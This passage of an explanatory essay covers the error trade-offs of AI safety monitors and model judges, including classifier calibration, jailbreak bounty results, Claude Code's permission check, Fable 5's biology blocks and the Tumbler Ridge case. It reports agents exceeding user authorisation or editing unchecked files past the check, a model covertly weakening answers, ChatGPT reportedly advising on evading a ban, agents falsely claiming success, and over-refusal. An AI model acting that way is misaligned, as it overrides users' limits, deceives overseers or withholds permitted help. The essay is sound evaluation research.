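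The test avoids the mistake of simply choosing the threshold that passes the most harmless cases while keeping the error rate on the calibration data within the cap. When Messoudi and Mansar chose thresholds this way, the error rate on new data exceeded the cap in 52% of settings, by 1.2 percentage points on average across all settings. Such a threshold leaves no margin, so chance pushes the error rate over the cap about half the time.

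Treating the scores as probabilities caused larger failures, with error rates that exceeded the cap by an average of 7.1 points and a maximum of 73. In one case with a cap of 15%, a monitor passed 95% of harmless prompts, but 61% of the prompts it passed were harmful. With Learn Then Test, error rates exceeded the cap by an average of 0.1 points, though the method often approved no threshold.

All of these caps are far too loose for rare threats. If one case in 100,000 is a threat, a useful cap might be one in a million. Approval would then require at least 2.3 million passed cases, all correctly labelled and none of them a threat.

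### Why miss rates are harder to know

A busy service produces plenty of harmless cases for measuring false alarms, but real threats are scarce, and someone has to find and label each one. When Anthropic tested the automated check in Claude Code in early 2026, it used 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions but only 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The check missed about nine of the 52 (17%). The table shows how uncertain such a result is and how the uncertainty would shrink with more cases.

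| Threats tested | Threats missed | 95% confidence interval for the miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | 9 | 9% to 30% |
| 520 | 90 | 14% to 21% |
| 5,200 | 900 | 16% to 18% |

With 52 cases, the number of threats that get through is uncertain by a factor of three, before any uncertainty about the base rate.

The interval accounts only for random variation, and other errors may be larger. Anthropic collected the 52 actions from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. This leaves out dangerous actions that nobody noticed, which may also be the hardest for a monitor to recognise. Anthropic also used its set of real cases to tune the first stage of the check and to compare designs, which tends to make the measured miss rate lower than the rate on new cases.

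Developers can generate as many synthetic threats as they like, but the result then depends on what they generate. The same check missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, with an interval of about 4% to 7%. This estimate is more precise, but leaking data is a different kind of harm from exceeding a user's instructions, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from using synthetic cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test with deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a miss rate well above 17%, partly because the check doesn't examine some edits to files.

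Attackers make a chosen error rate even harder to keep because they adapt their requests to the monitor. Berlin observes that malicious traffic changes quickly while harmless traffic is more stable, so a false alarm rate measured last month is more likely to still hold than a miss rate. Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* that labelled examples don't cover the new attacks and kinds of harm that regularly appear. In *Beyond Aggregate Risk*, a threshold that relied on matching the attacker's exact words failed once those words were gone, and violations rose to 4.8% on average and 60% in the worst case, against the same kind of budget. Recalibrating on the new attacks fixed this, but a developer can do that only after finding examples of them.

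Some methods avoid assumptions about future traffic by correcting themselves as they run. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses one such method, conformal decision theory, which controls the long-run error rate no matter how the data change. The method adjusts its caution after each error, so it needs data on which decisions were wrong. Users who are blocked by mistake can complain, which gives a developer some feedback on false alarms. A successful attacker has no reason to report a miss, so the developer would have to check a random sample of passed cases. If one in a million passed cases were a missed threat, a sample of 10,000 would have about a 1% chance of containing one.

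## AI safety classifiers in use

Companies release AI products before they know how common threats are or how many their monitors miss, so they have to choose between risking more false alarms and risking more missed threats. Anthropic and OpenAI have made this choice several times since 2025, with different results.

### Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic uses Constitutional Classifiers to keep its models from helping people build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The classifiers are language models that read a user's request and the guarded model's answer, and stop the answer if it looks dangerous. They are trained using a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden topics. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a list that permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids advice on purifying restricted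 chemicals. Another language model then writes conversations about both permitted and forbidden topics for the classifiers to learn from.

Anthropic's first prototype leaned heavily toward false alarms. The company invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that gets detailed answers to nearly all forbidden questions. Nobody found one in an estimated 3,000-plus hours of trying, but the prototype refused far more requests than later versions did.

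Sharma and colleagues then trained a second version that was less disruptive to users. It refused over 95% of a set of machine-written attacks, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. On real traffic, it raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 3,800 extra refusals per million conversations. This estimate is rough because it is based on only about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations. The classifiers also increased computation by 23.7%.

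*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version. A probe that uses little compute screens all traffic and sends about 5.5% of it to a more accurate second stage, which clears about 99% of what it receives and flags the rest, 0.05% of all traffic. If every request the probe flagged were refused, the system would refuse about 14 times as many requests as the 2025 classifiers did. Because those requests go to the second stage instead, the probe can produce this many false alarms without most users noticing.

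The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% compares two different measures. The first figure counts extra refusals by classifiers that screened only for chemical weapons. The second counts flags in a month-long trial of classifiers that screened for all four kinds of weapon and scored real conversations without blocking any. The wider coverage makes the fall more impressive. Neither figure separates false alarms from real threats, but nearly all the flagged conversations were probably harmless because real threats are so rare.

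Cunningham and colleagues could not count missed threats in real traffic, so they paid people to attack four classifier designs. The researchers classified an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Attack queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate classifiers for requests and answers, as in 2025** | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 |
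| **One classifier that reads both together** | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 |
| **Two stages, both language models** | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 |
| **Two stages, with probes** | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 |

The last design seems to have reduced false alarms without missing more attacks, which would mean its sensitivity improved. But the evidence on misses is weaker than the evidence on false alarms. One success in 198,000 queries is compatible with a true rate as high as 2.8 per 100,000, which is above the 2025 design's rate. The questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Experts outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, using automated tools and a lot of effort.

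### The automatic check in Claude Code

The check that approves or blocks commands in Claude Code also has two stages, but both use the same language model and read the same user messages and agent actions. Only the last instruction differs. Anthropic instructs the first stage to "err on the side of blocking" and to answer yes or no immediately. The second stage reviews whatever the first one blocked, and reasons before deciding. Anthropic tested both stages on ordinary actions and on real "overeager" ones, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised.

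| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| **First stage alone** | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| **Both stages** | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95% of the false alarms but lets through about 11% of the dangerous actions that reach it. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the second stage is worthwhile only if a miss is less than about 780 times as harmful as a false alarm.

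That ratio looks low, because Anthropic has limited the harm from false alarms. When the check blocks an action, the session continues. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach without trying to get around the block, and it usually succeeds. A missed threat can destroy a production database, which is much worse than a retry. By this reasoning, the first stage might do better on its own.

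But retries cause little disruption only while false alarms are rare. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code stops and asks the user, or ends the process if there is no user to ask. A session would reach 20 blocks after about 235 harmless actions at a false alarm rate of 8.5%, and after about 5,000 at 0.4%. Stopping to ask hands the decisions back to people, who caught only 13.6% of dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment with paid testers. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, which uses the two-stage check, include at least one block.

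In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's shared history.

*Measuring the Permission Gate*, the independent stress test from April 2026, focuses on this weakness. In its 128 tasks, the agent has to delete old branches of code, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files, and many of the tasks leave the exact targets unclear. The agent attempted 253 changes, 142 of them to things the user had not authorised it to change. The check missed 115 of those 142 (81.0%) and blocked 22 of the 111 authorised changes (19.8%).

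Part of the gap between 17% and 81% comes from actions that the check never examines. Claude Code lets the agent edit project files without a check because users can review the edits later. In the stress test, the project contained files that recorded the state of jobs, services and stored objects, and the agent often edited these files directly when it could not find the usual command. Unchecked edits account for 51 of the 115 misses.

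The check also did badly on the other actions, missing 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocking 31.9% of the authorised ones. It blocked authorised actions slightly more often than unauthorised ones, so its sensitivity was about zero and changing the threshold could not have helped.

The choice of cases probably explains most of this difference. Someone had already noticed a problem with each of Anthropic's 52 overeager actions, whereas the stress test puts permitted and forbidden targets side by side, such as two jobs that differ only in their owner. The stress-test paper says its figures don't contradict Anthropic's because the two tests measure different workloads. A language model labeled the stress test's actions, and a human reviewer agreed with it on 44 of 50.

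In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeated the 128 tasks with a newer version of Claude Code and two rival products. Claude Code's check now missed 54% of unauthorised actions and blocked 37% of authorised ones. The check often lacked the information it needed. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For instance, a request to delete old files might not mention that the user meant only their own.

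Yang and colleagues then added a sentence to each request stating what the agent was allowed to change, and ran the checks again on the same actions.

| | Misses, original request | Misses, scope stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, scope stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Code** | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| **Codex** | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| **Qwen Code** | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

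Both kinds of error fell for every product, which moving a threshold could not have achieved. The figures for Claude Code's misses are imprecise because they cover only 24 unauthorised actions and the check's decisions vary. The check missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions on three occasions. The added sentences came from the answer key, so they were more complete than what a typical user would write. Still, they helped the agents even more than they helped the checks. In 384 new runs with the scope stated, no agent attempted an unauthorised action.

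When Yang and colleagues switched Claude Code's check to a stronger model, Claude Opus 5.5, misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1 of 24. They fell only because the model declined to give a verdict in the second stage, and Claude Code treats a missing verdict as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, false alarms rose from 23 to 134.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked Anthropic's check over two weeks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the check more context, such as whether a code repository is public. The check then missed 7% of Apollo's attacks, down from 12%. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that automatic approval would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its subscription plans. In August, it had advised Claude Code users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems.

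### Claude Fable 5 and biology

Anthropic accepted far more false alarms when it released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and blocked almost all biology questions. According to Anthropic, the model outperformed experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give a malicious user capabilities not available anywhere else.

The company also argued that harmful and beneficial requests in biology are hard to tell apart. Researchers have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on toxic components of snake venom. A skilled attacker can present a dangerous task as ordinary research. In signal detection theory, this means the curves for harmful and beneficial requests overlap heavily.

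Anthropic estimated that a more precise classifier would have delayed the whole model's release by weeks or months. Blocking biology questions instead let everyone else use the model sooner, and a weaker model still answered the blocked questions.

Complaints about Claude Fable 5's safeguards began as soon as it was released. *Why Anthropic’s Mythos-class Claude Fable 5 refuses to answer basic biology questions* (2026) appeared in The News International the next day. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Andrej Karpathy, an OpenAI co-founder who had joined Anthropic the month before the release, praised the model but called its safeguards "a little too trigger-happy for launch".

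The angriest criticism concerned a different safeguard. When Fable 5 detected certain requests about building advanced AI systems, it gave a deliberately weakened answer without telling the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Nathan Lambert, who works on open AI models, called the practice "appalling". Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to develop an AI scientist, objected that it would hinder people who build AI to study cancer or Alzheimer's disease. Anthropic apologised within about a day and agreed to make the restriction visible, but warned that users might see more false alarms during the change.

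The strongest argument against the biology block starts from Anthropic's own belief that AI's greatest opportunity to benefit the world lies in biology and medicine. If so, a false alarm that sends a medical researcher to a weaker model may delay a treatment, which is much worse than annoying a student. Anthropic replies that the block was temporary and that it is working on separate access for researchers. That reply becomes less convincing the longer researchers have to wait.

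On 7 August, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. The company had rewritten the constitution to describe harmless uses in detail, consulted internal and outside experts, and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, biology-related switches to the weaker model fell by about 85%. Fable 5 could now interpret lab results, discuss symptoms and help students, but it still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to the weaker model.

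The 85% reduction doesn't show how much better the classifier became, because some of it may come from distinguishing harmless questions more accurately and some from no longer treating certain topics as forbidden. Anthropic says it verified that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests (those with both beneficial and harmful uses), but it gives no miss rate. The reduction also depends on how Anthropic defines a false alarm. If a vaccine researcher's virology question goes to a weaker model, Anthropic would count that as a correct decision, though the researcher would probably call it a false alarm.

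As of the autumn, Anthropic still advises against using Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, for professional biology research or drug development, according to its *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. It also tells people who work in cybersecurity to expect "high fallback rates", although the models can help with routine security tasks. Anthropic charges for requests that its biology classifiers block before any answer appears, but not for the equivalent blocks in cybersecurity. It says that charging disrupts coordinated attacks, and that false alarm rates are lowest in biology and the other categories it charges for.

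Anthropic has since added biology classifiers similar to Fable 5's to Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5 did not have them, and Anthropic attributes the change to the newer model's greater abilities. The company has also opened a programme that gives verified life-science organisations access to its most capable models, and another for security work that covers some Opus models.

Verifying users is a better way to reduce false alarms than raising the blocking threshold for everyone. A question about growing a virus is much less likely to come from an attacker if a known vaccine laboratory sends it, so the classifier should require stronger evidence before blocking it. The threshold can stay low for anonymous users. However, an attacker who is inside a verified organisation or steals its account would also get the higher threshold.

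### The Tumbler Ridge attack

OpenAI faces criticism for the opposite error. Ali reports in *B.C. reviewing legal options against OpenAI in Tumbler Ridge tragedy* that an 18-year-old killed eight people and wounded several others in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. The province has sued OpenAI in California. The lawsuit alleges that the company had flagged the attacker's conversations with ChatGPT but failed to warn the police, according to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Knew of Alarming Chats Before Tumbler Ridge Shooting* (2026). It also alleges that OpenAI never delivered the safety reforms it promised after the attack.

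If the allegation is correct, the monitor worked and the failure came afterwards. OpenAI had also banned the attacker from ChatGPT, but a ban prevents little harm if the user can return with a new account. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the chatbot reportedly gave the attacker tips on avoiding another ban.

A company has good reason to set a higher threshold for calling the police than for banning an account, because a mistaken call does more harm than a mistaken ban. It can bring armed officers to the home of someone who was writing fiction or expressing anger, and it may discourage troubled people from talking about violent thoughts. The right threshold depends on how many flagged users are dangerous and how often the police can stop them.

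Suppose one in 10,000 of the users a company bans for violent conversations would attack someone, and a police visit would prevent one in ten of those attacks. Reporting every banned user to the police would then lead to 100,000 visits for each attack prevented. If one in 100 would attack someone, it would lead to 1,000. Many people would accept 1,000 visits to prevent an attack but not 100,000.

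The attack alone can't show which figure is closer to the truth. This user drew attention because eight people died, while users who had similar conversations but hurt nobody stay out of the news. To judge OpenAI's threshold fairly, an investigator would need to know how many accounts the company had flagged for similar reasons, how many it had reported, and what their owners did next. Besides banning the account or calling the police, OpenAI could have had a trained person review the case further, just as a second stage re-examines what a first stage has flagged.

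The political response has focused on missed threats. British Columbia's attorney general asked the federal government to change the Criminal Code to make AI companies accountable (The Canadian Press, *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change*, 2026). Lawsuits over missed threats could lead AI companies to report too many people, just as fines lead banks to over-report in Takáts's model.

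### Age prediction in ChatGPT

OpenAI, by contrast, leans toward false alarms when it estimates its users' ages. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether an account belongs to someone under 18, based on the user's stated age, the account's age, the times of day the user is active, and patterns of use. If the model predicts that the user may be a minor, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, sexual role play and depictions of self-harm. OpenAI also applies the safer settings when it isn't confident about someone's age or has too little information.

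A false alarm here means treating an adult as a teenager. The adult can quickly restore full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company, but this means giving up some privacy to correct someone else's mistake. OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that predictions can change and move an adult's account into the teenage version, so long-standing users may also be misclassified.

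OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* ranks teenagers' safety above privacy and freedom when these conflict. Taken literally, that ranking would justify treating everyone as a teenager until they proved otherwise. OpenAI doesn't go that far, so it must give adults' privacy and freedom some weight, but it hasn't quantified that weight.

Age prediction also has an advantage over monitors for attacks, because teenagers are more common than attacks. Suppose that 10% of accounts belong to minors and that the model misclassifies 10% of minors and 10% of adults. Of 10,000 accounts, it would restrict 900 minors, miss 100 and wrongly restrict 900 adults. Half of its alarms would be right, compared with about one in 1,100 for the monitor in the million-exchange example. OpenAI's announcement gives no error rates, so the real figures could be much better or worse.

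Corrections will come mostly from adults wrongly placed in the teenage version, because they have a reason to complain and a way to prove the error. Teenagers in the adult version have no reason to report the mistake. If OpenAI improved its model using only users' corrections, the model would learn to restrict fewer people, and OpenAI would get little warning when the model began to miss more teenagers.

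### Which errors the public can see

The same imbalance affects most of these systems to some degree.

| | Who notices a false alarm | How a miss comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| **Constitutional Classifiers** | The user whose answer stops | A paid attacker reports it, or someone traces real harm to a conversation |
| **Claude Code's check** | The agent, and sometimes the user | The user discovers the damage |
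| **Fable 5's biology classifier** | The user, who sees a notice | Someone traces real harm to a conversation |
| **Reports to the police** | The person the police contact | An attack happens, and someone investigates |
| **Age prediction** | The adult who loses access to some content | A parent notices, if anyone does |

Missed threats are generally hard to notice. Claude Code is the main exception, because users usually notice a deleted file, although they may not notice a leaked password. A missed biological weapons threat might be discovered years later or never, since nobody can easily tell whether an attacker had help from a chatbot.

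Companies can also hide false alarms. Users of Fable 5 could complain about weakened answers on AI research only because Anthropic disclosed the practice in a 319-page document about the model. Visible notices lead to more complaints, but the company can learn about its errors from them. Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests and uses the reports to narrow its safeguards, but it has no comparable source of reports about missed threats.

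Public pressure is a poor guide to the right threshold. Complaints push a company to reduce false alarms as long as there is no disaster. A disaster pushes it to accept more of them, whether or not the earlier threshold was reasonable. Anthropic loosened its biology classifier after two months in which users could see the false alarms but nobody could count the missed threats. That may well have been the right decision, but outsiders can't check it without a miss rate.

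Outsiders can learn about some misses by testing a product themselves, as researchers did in the two studies of ambiguous coding tasks, but they can't recreate a company's decision about a particular person. Much of what the public knows about the Tumbler Ridge conversations comes from a journalist. Vennavally-Rao (2026) reports in *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* that the journalist was still trying to get answers from OpenAI in September. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered the company to produce documents about the case, and OpenAI is challenging the order, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order* (2026).

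## Error leanings measured in trained language models

Anthropic and OpenAI chose how far their classifiers should favor false alarms over missed threats, or the reverse. Many language models judge requests, actions or other models' work using only an instruction or a question, without a threshold, and most of them still make one kind of error more often than the other.

### Telling a leaning from inaccuracy

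Suppose two models decide which requests to refuse, and half of the requests are harmful.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Correct decisions | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Model A** | 95% | 40% | 77.5% | 1.9 | −0.70 |
| **Model B** | 60% | 5% | 77.5% | 1.9 | +0.70 |

Models A and B separate harmful requests from harmless ones equally well and are right equally often. But A makes eight false alarms for every miss, while B has the reverse ratio.

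A leaning on a test isn't necessarily a mistake. On the bell curves, the likelihood ratio at a model's threshold is e^(d′ × c), which is 0.27 for A and 3.7 for B. On this test, A acts as if a miss were 3.7 times as bad as a false alarm, and B as if a false alarm were 3.7 times as bad as a miss. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, A's decisions would be right if a miss were about 3,700 times as bad as a false alarm, and even B's would be right only if a miss were about 270 times as bad.

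*Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini on a test of when to call a tool. The models' average accuracy across cases that need the tool and cases that don't is almost the same (65% and 64%), but Gemma rarely calls the tool even when it should, and Phi calls it in most cases, including many where it shouldn't.

A value of c describes a model only on a particular test, because changing the harmless cases can reverse its sign. Suppose a model refuses 95% of harmful requests, 30% of harmless requests that look harmful and 0.1% of ordinary ones. Its c is −0.56 if the test's harmless cases are all lookalikes and +0.72 if they are all ordinary requests.

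The separation also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three models over 168,000 factual judgements and found that one curve was up to about twice as wide as the other. Small differences in d′ between two prompts may therefore come from the shape of the curves.

### Refusing harmless requests

Over-refusal is a model's refusal of a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process. XSTest, released in 2023, measures over-refusal with 250 safe prompts of this kind and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A model that reacts only to words such as "kill" will refuse both sets, and a model that never refuses will do badly on the unsafe set.

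Models that take speech as input still often refuse harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), Qwen3-Omni refused 48.8% of harmless requests that seemed harmful, and MiMo-V2-Omni refused 45.4%. Adding a written description of the background lowered average over-refusal for every model, so some of these refusals probably occurred because the models missed evidence, not because they lean toward refusing.

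In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) measured d′ and c for 13 models on XSTest and 400 harmful requests from another collection. They gave each model 72 system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer writes. Some told the model to prioritize refusing unsafe requests, and others told it to prioritize answering, asking for clarification, or something else.

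The prompts mostly moved the threshold, c. Average c fell from 0.55 under the answering prompts to 0.30 under the refusal prompts, and all 13 models shifted toward refusing. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average here, this drop would raise refusals of harmful requests from 74% to 82% and refusals of harmless ones from 4% to 7%. More detailed instructions also lowered c, from 0.51 to 0.36, without reliably improving d′. A developer who rewrites a system prompt and sees more harmful requests refused should therefore check whether refusals of harmless requests have risen too.

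On average, c was positive under every kind of prompt, so these models leaned toward answering. The scoring may explain why this seems to contradict the many complaints about over-refusal. Gupta and Tanwisuth counted only plain refusals, so they scored a model as missing a harmful request if it responded with a safe alternative or a question. A small language model labelled the responses, and a human rater agreed with its labels on only 72 of 105. The comparison between prompts is more reliable than the sign of c, since the same scoring applied to all of them. The three most capable models answered only 28 to 30 requests each, too few to rank them.

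Stand-alone guard models, which only classify requests, are also sensitive to wording. Karne took indirect harmful requests that the guarded model had answered and shifted Qwen3Guard's activations in the direction corresponding to blunter wording. The share flagged rose from 26% to 100%, even though the text was unchanged.

### Errors in clinical notes

If training gave each model one stable leaning, the model would show it whenever the task and the costs were the same. Zhang and Beheshti (2026) provide a good test of this in *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*. They gave 15 open models medical notes in English, Chinese and Japanese and asked whether each note contained an error. Each note with an error had a correct counterpart that differed by one sentence, but the models saw only one note at a time.

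Most of the models could hardly do the task. Random guessing would judge both notes in a pair correctly 25% of the time. Thirteen of the 15 models did worse, mainly because they gave both notes the same answer, and the best averaged 28%. GPT-5 mini, which Zhang and Beheshti tested on one English dataset for comparison, reached 42%. When sensitivity is this low, the leaning determines most of the answers. It can also make a poor model look good. On that English dataset, the three models with the highest F1, a standard score that combines the hit rate with precision, flagged about 95% of all notes and judged only 5% to 6% of pairs correctly.

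Zhang and Beheshti classed a model as biased toward "error" if it flagged at least 60% of notes, biased toward "no error" if it flagged fewer than 40%, and balanced if it fell in between. Eight of the 15 models changed category between datasets. Seven of them moved to or from the balanced category, and only Qwen 3-8B switched from one bias to the other, flagging 36% of the Chinese notes and 69% of the Japanese ones.

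Even that reversal is doubtful. About 64% of the Japanese notes contained errors, so flagging 69% is close to correct. Both flagging rates also average over neutral and cautious instructions. With neutral instructions, Qwen 3-8B flagged too many notes in both languages. With cautious instructions, it flagged about 5% of the Chinese notes and just under half of the Japanese ones. UltraMedical 8B shows a clearer reversal. With the same neutral instructions, it flagged 75% of the notes in one English dataset (c = −0.70) and 25% of the Japanese ones (c = +0.71).

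The cautious instructions told models to prefer "no error" when the evidence was ambiguous. On at least one dataset, seven of the 15 models went from a bias toward "error" to a bias toward "no error" when they received them. The published rates for Llama 3.1-70B on one English dataset give the following:

| Instructions | Faulty notes flagged | Correct notes flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
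| **Neutral** | 78% | 61% | 0.50 | −0.53 |
| **Cautious** | 26% | 13% | 0.49 | +0.90 |

One added instruction moved the threshold by 1.4 standard deviations and left sensitivity unchanged.

These results count against the single, stable bias that error management theory describes. Under that theory, the leaning should depend on how much harm each error does. It can therefore differ between situations, as in Haselton and Buss's predictions about men and women, but overlooking a wrong diagnosis is just as harmful in Japanese as in English. The datasets also differ in their sources and kinds of error, so something other than language may have changed the leaning, but none of these differences is an obvious reason to value a miss differently. These were mostly small open models, and more capable ones may be more consistent.

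### Language models as judges

Developers also use language models to check whether another model's work is sound. Here a miss means accepting faulty work, and a false alarm means rejecting sound work.

Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *OSReward*, had 27 models judge whether an AI agent had completed its task in each of 1,019 recorded sessions on a computer or phone. People had already determined the correct answers. The models accepted failed sessions far more often than they rejected successful ones. The mix of sessions explains only a little of this difference. Since 57% of the sessions had failed, a judge with equal error rates on failed and successful sessions would have made about 1.3 wrong acceptances for each wrong rejection.

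The agents' own reports may be the reason. The judges relied more on what the agent wrote than on the screenshots, and they often accepted sessions in which the agent had failed but declared success. These errors may come from relying on the wrong evidence rather than from a lenient threshold. If so, telling the judges to be stricter would make them reject more successful sessions as well.

Small language models that judge written answers make similar errors. In *SLMJury* (2026), the three best judges made 60% to 65% of their errors by accepting a wrong answer. That share depends on how many of the answers were wrong, so it is weaker evidence of a leaning than separate error rates for right and wrong answers would be.

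Other judges are strict. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compares a model's grades with human grades for answers to legal questions. The model rejected 15% of the answers people considered correct and accepted 3% of those they considered incorrect, which gives a c of about −0.4. It tended to reject answers that were consistent with the facts but incomplete.

Language models judging the same material can also lean towards opposite errors. In *UDHRBench* (2026), four models looked for human rights violations in other models' answers. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they flagged acceptable answers, and ChatGPT did the reverse. Fanar missed up to 20 violations for each false alarm, but only about five once its instructions included worked examples. Anyone using a language model as a judge should therefore measure both error rates on their own material and with their own instructions.

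### Inaction and the answer "no"

People often judge harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing, a tendency known as omission bias. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2025 study by Cheung and colleagues, which used 13 moral dilemmas, found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. The test in *OMIT the Action* uses 218 dilemmas.

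Each dilemma comes in two versions. In one, for example, a friend will put down a badly injured deer only if told to. In the other, the friend will do it unless stopped. Someone who thinks the deer should die ought to tell the friend to go ahead in the first version and not interfere in the second. A model shows omission bias if it does nothing in both versions, since the deer then lives in one and dies in the other.

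The share of dilemmas with this pattern ranged from 55% for Gemma 3 12B to 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini leaned the other way, choosing to act in both versions of 23% of dilemmas. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias. Lee, Song and colleagues selected these dilemmas for disagreement between ethical theories, so the rates would be lower on ordinary ones. The average across models was 30% on the selected dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of all their valid dilemmas. Most of the models are also old or small, so the results are weak evidence about the most capable models of late 2026.

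In this test, doing nothing always means answering "no", so a model that prefers the word "no" would look the same as one with an omission bias.

Dong and colleagues did separate them, using questions about everyday objects, such as whether it is wise to use a humidifier in a very dry room or in a dangerously wet one. A fixed rule computes the correct answers. Of the 21 models whose leaning they could measure well, 18 answered "yes" less often than the rule warranted. The researchers then gave 16 models reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake, so that "no" meant acting. In four models, the reluctance was mostly a preference for the word "no". The other twelve remained reluctant to act, as did Jev, which can't have a preference for "no" because it outputs a probability instead of a word.

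Reluctance to act didn't depend on size alone, since two releases of Mistral Small with the same number of parameters leaned in opposite directions. A model's leaning on these questions also didn't reliably predict its leaning on four other tests of when to act.

AI agents leaned toward acting in *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests them on tasks they should carry out and tasks they should decline, though Anthropic's models were close to neutral. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 leaned further toward acting than GPT-5.4 (a c of 0.47 against 0.13) and was also better at telling the two kinds of task apart (a d′ of 1.78 against 1.37). Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, c rose from 0.49 to 0.76 while d′ hardly changed, so an upgrade can change how readily an agent acts without improving its judgement.

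### Decisions with stated costs

The measurements so far compare models with a neutral point that may be wrong. A stricter test is to tell a model how bad each error is and see whether it decides accordingly.

*High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (Yamin, Kelly and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, each at three levels of reasoning, on 1,248 variants of written emergency medicine cases. It asked each model for the probability that a patient needed emergency care, then asked in a separate conversation whether to send the patient to an emergency department. The probability threshold that best fits a model's decisions, given its own estimates, implies a cost ratio between missed emergencies and unnecessary referrals.

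When the researchers stated no costs, the models acted as if missed emergencies were worse than false alarms, but how much worse depended on the model and its level of reasoning. The researchers then stated cost ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. GPT-5.4 followed them closely even with minimal reasoning. GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek's models followed them closely when they reasoned first, but barely responded to them without much reasoning. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 always moved in the right direction, but not far enough at the extreme ratios.

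Following the stated ratio still doesn't guarantee the best decisions, because most of the models' probabilities were poorly calibrated. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues suggest correcting for this by choosing the threshold from cases that local doctors have reviewed.

The researchers also use their method to reinterpret an earlier finding that ChatGPT Health, a consumer service, recognised only 48% of emergencies while sending about 10% of other patients to hospital. They attribute much of this to an unstated preference against referral, but that can't be most of the explanation. Although they could not test the service itself, the probabilities from the models they did test ranked patients well, with areas under the ROC curve of at least 0.95. If the scores for emergencies and for other patients follow bell curves of equal width, that is enough to catch about 85% of emergencies at the same false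 alarm rate. Moving the threshold would not close the gap between 48% and 85%, and the researchers acknowledge that the service did worse than its threshold alone would explain. The 48% also comes from 64 emergencies that appear to be 16 variants each of only four cases.

Small models are much less consistent. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) gave six of them 200 cases from fields such as finance and education. They weighted the two kinds of error at ratios between 10:1 and 1:10, and stated these ratios in eight ways, including as insurance and as bets. Each model reported a probability and a decision in the same reply. When the models answered directly, between a quarter and a half of the decisions contradicted the threshold rule applied to the model's own probability. Coin tosses would contradict it half the time. Step-by-step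 reasoning cut the rate to between 5% and 8% for the three models that were best at it, but it was still 15% to 50% for the other three.

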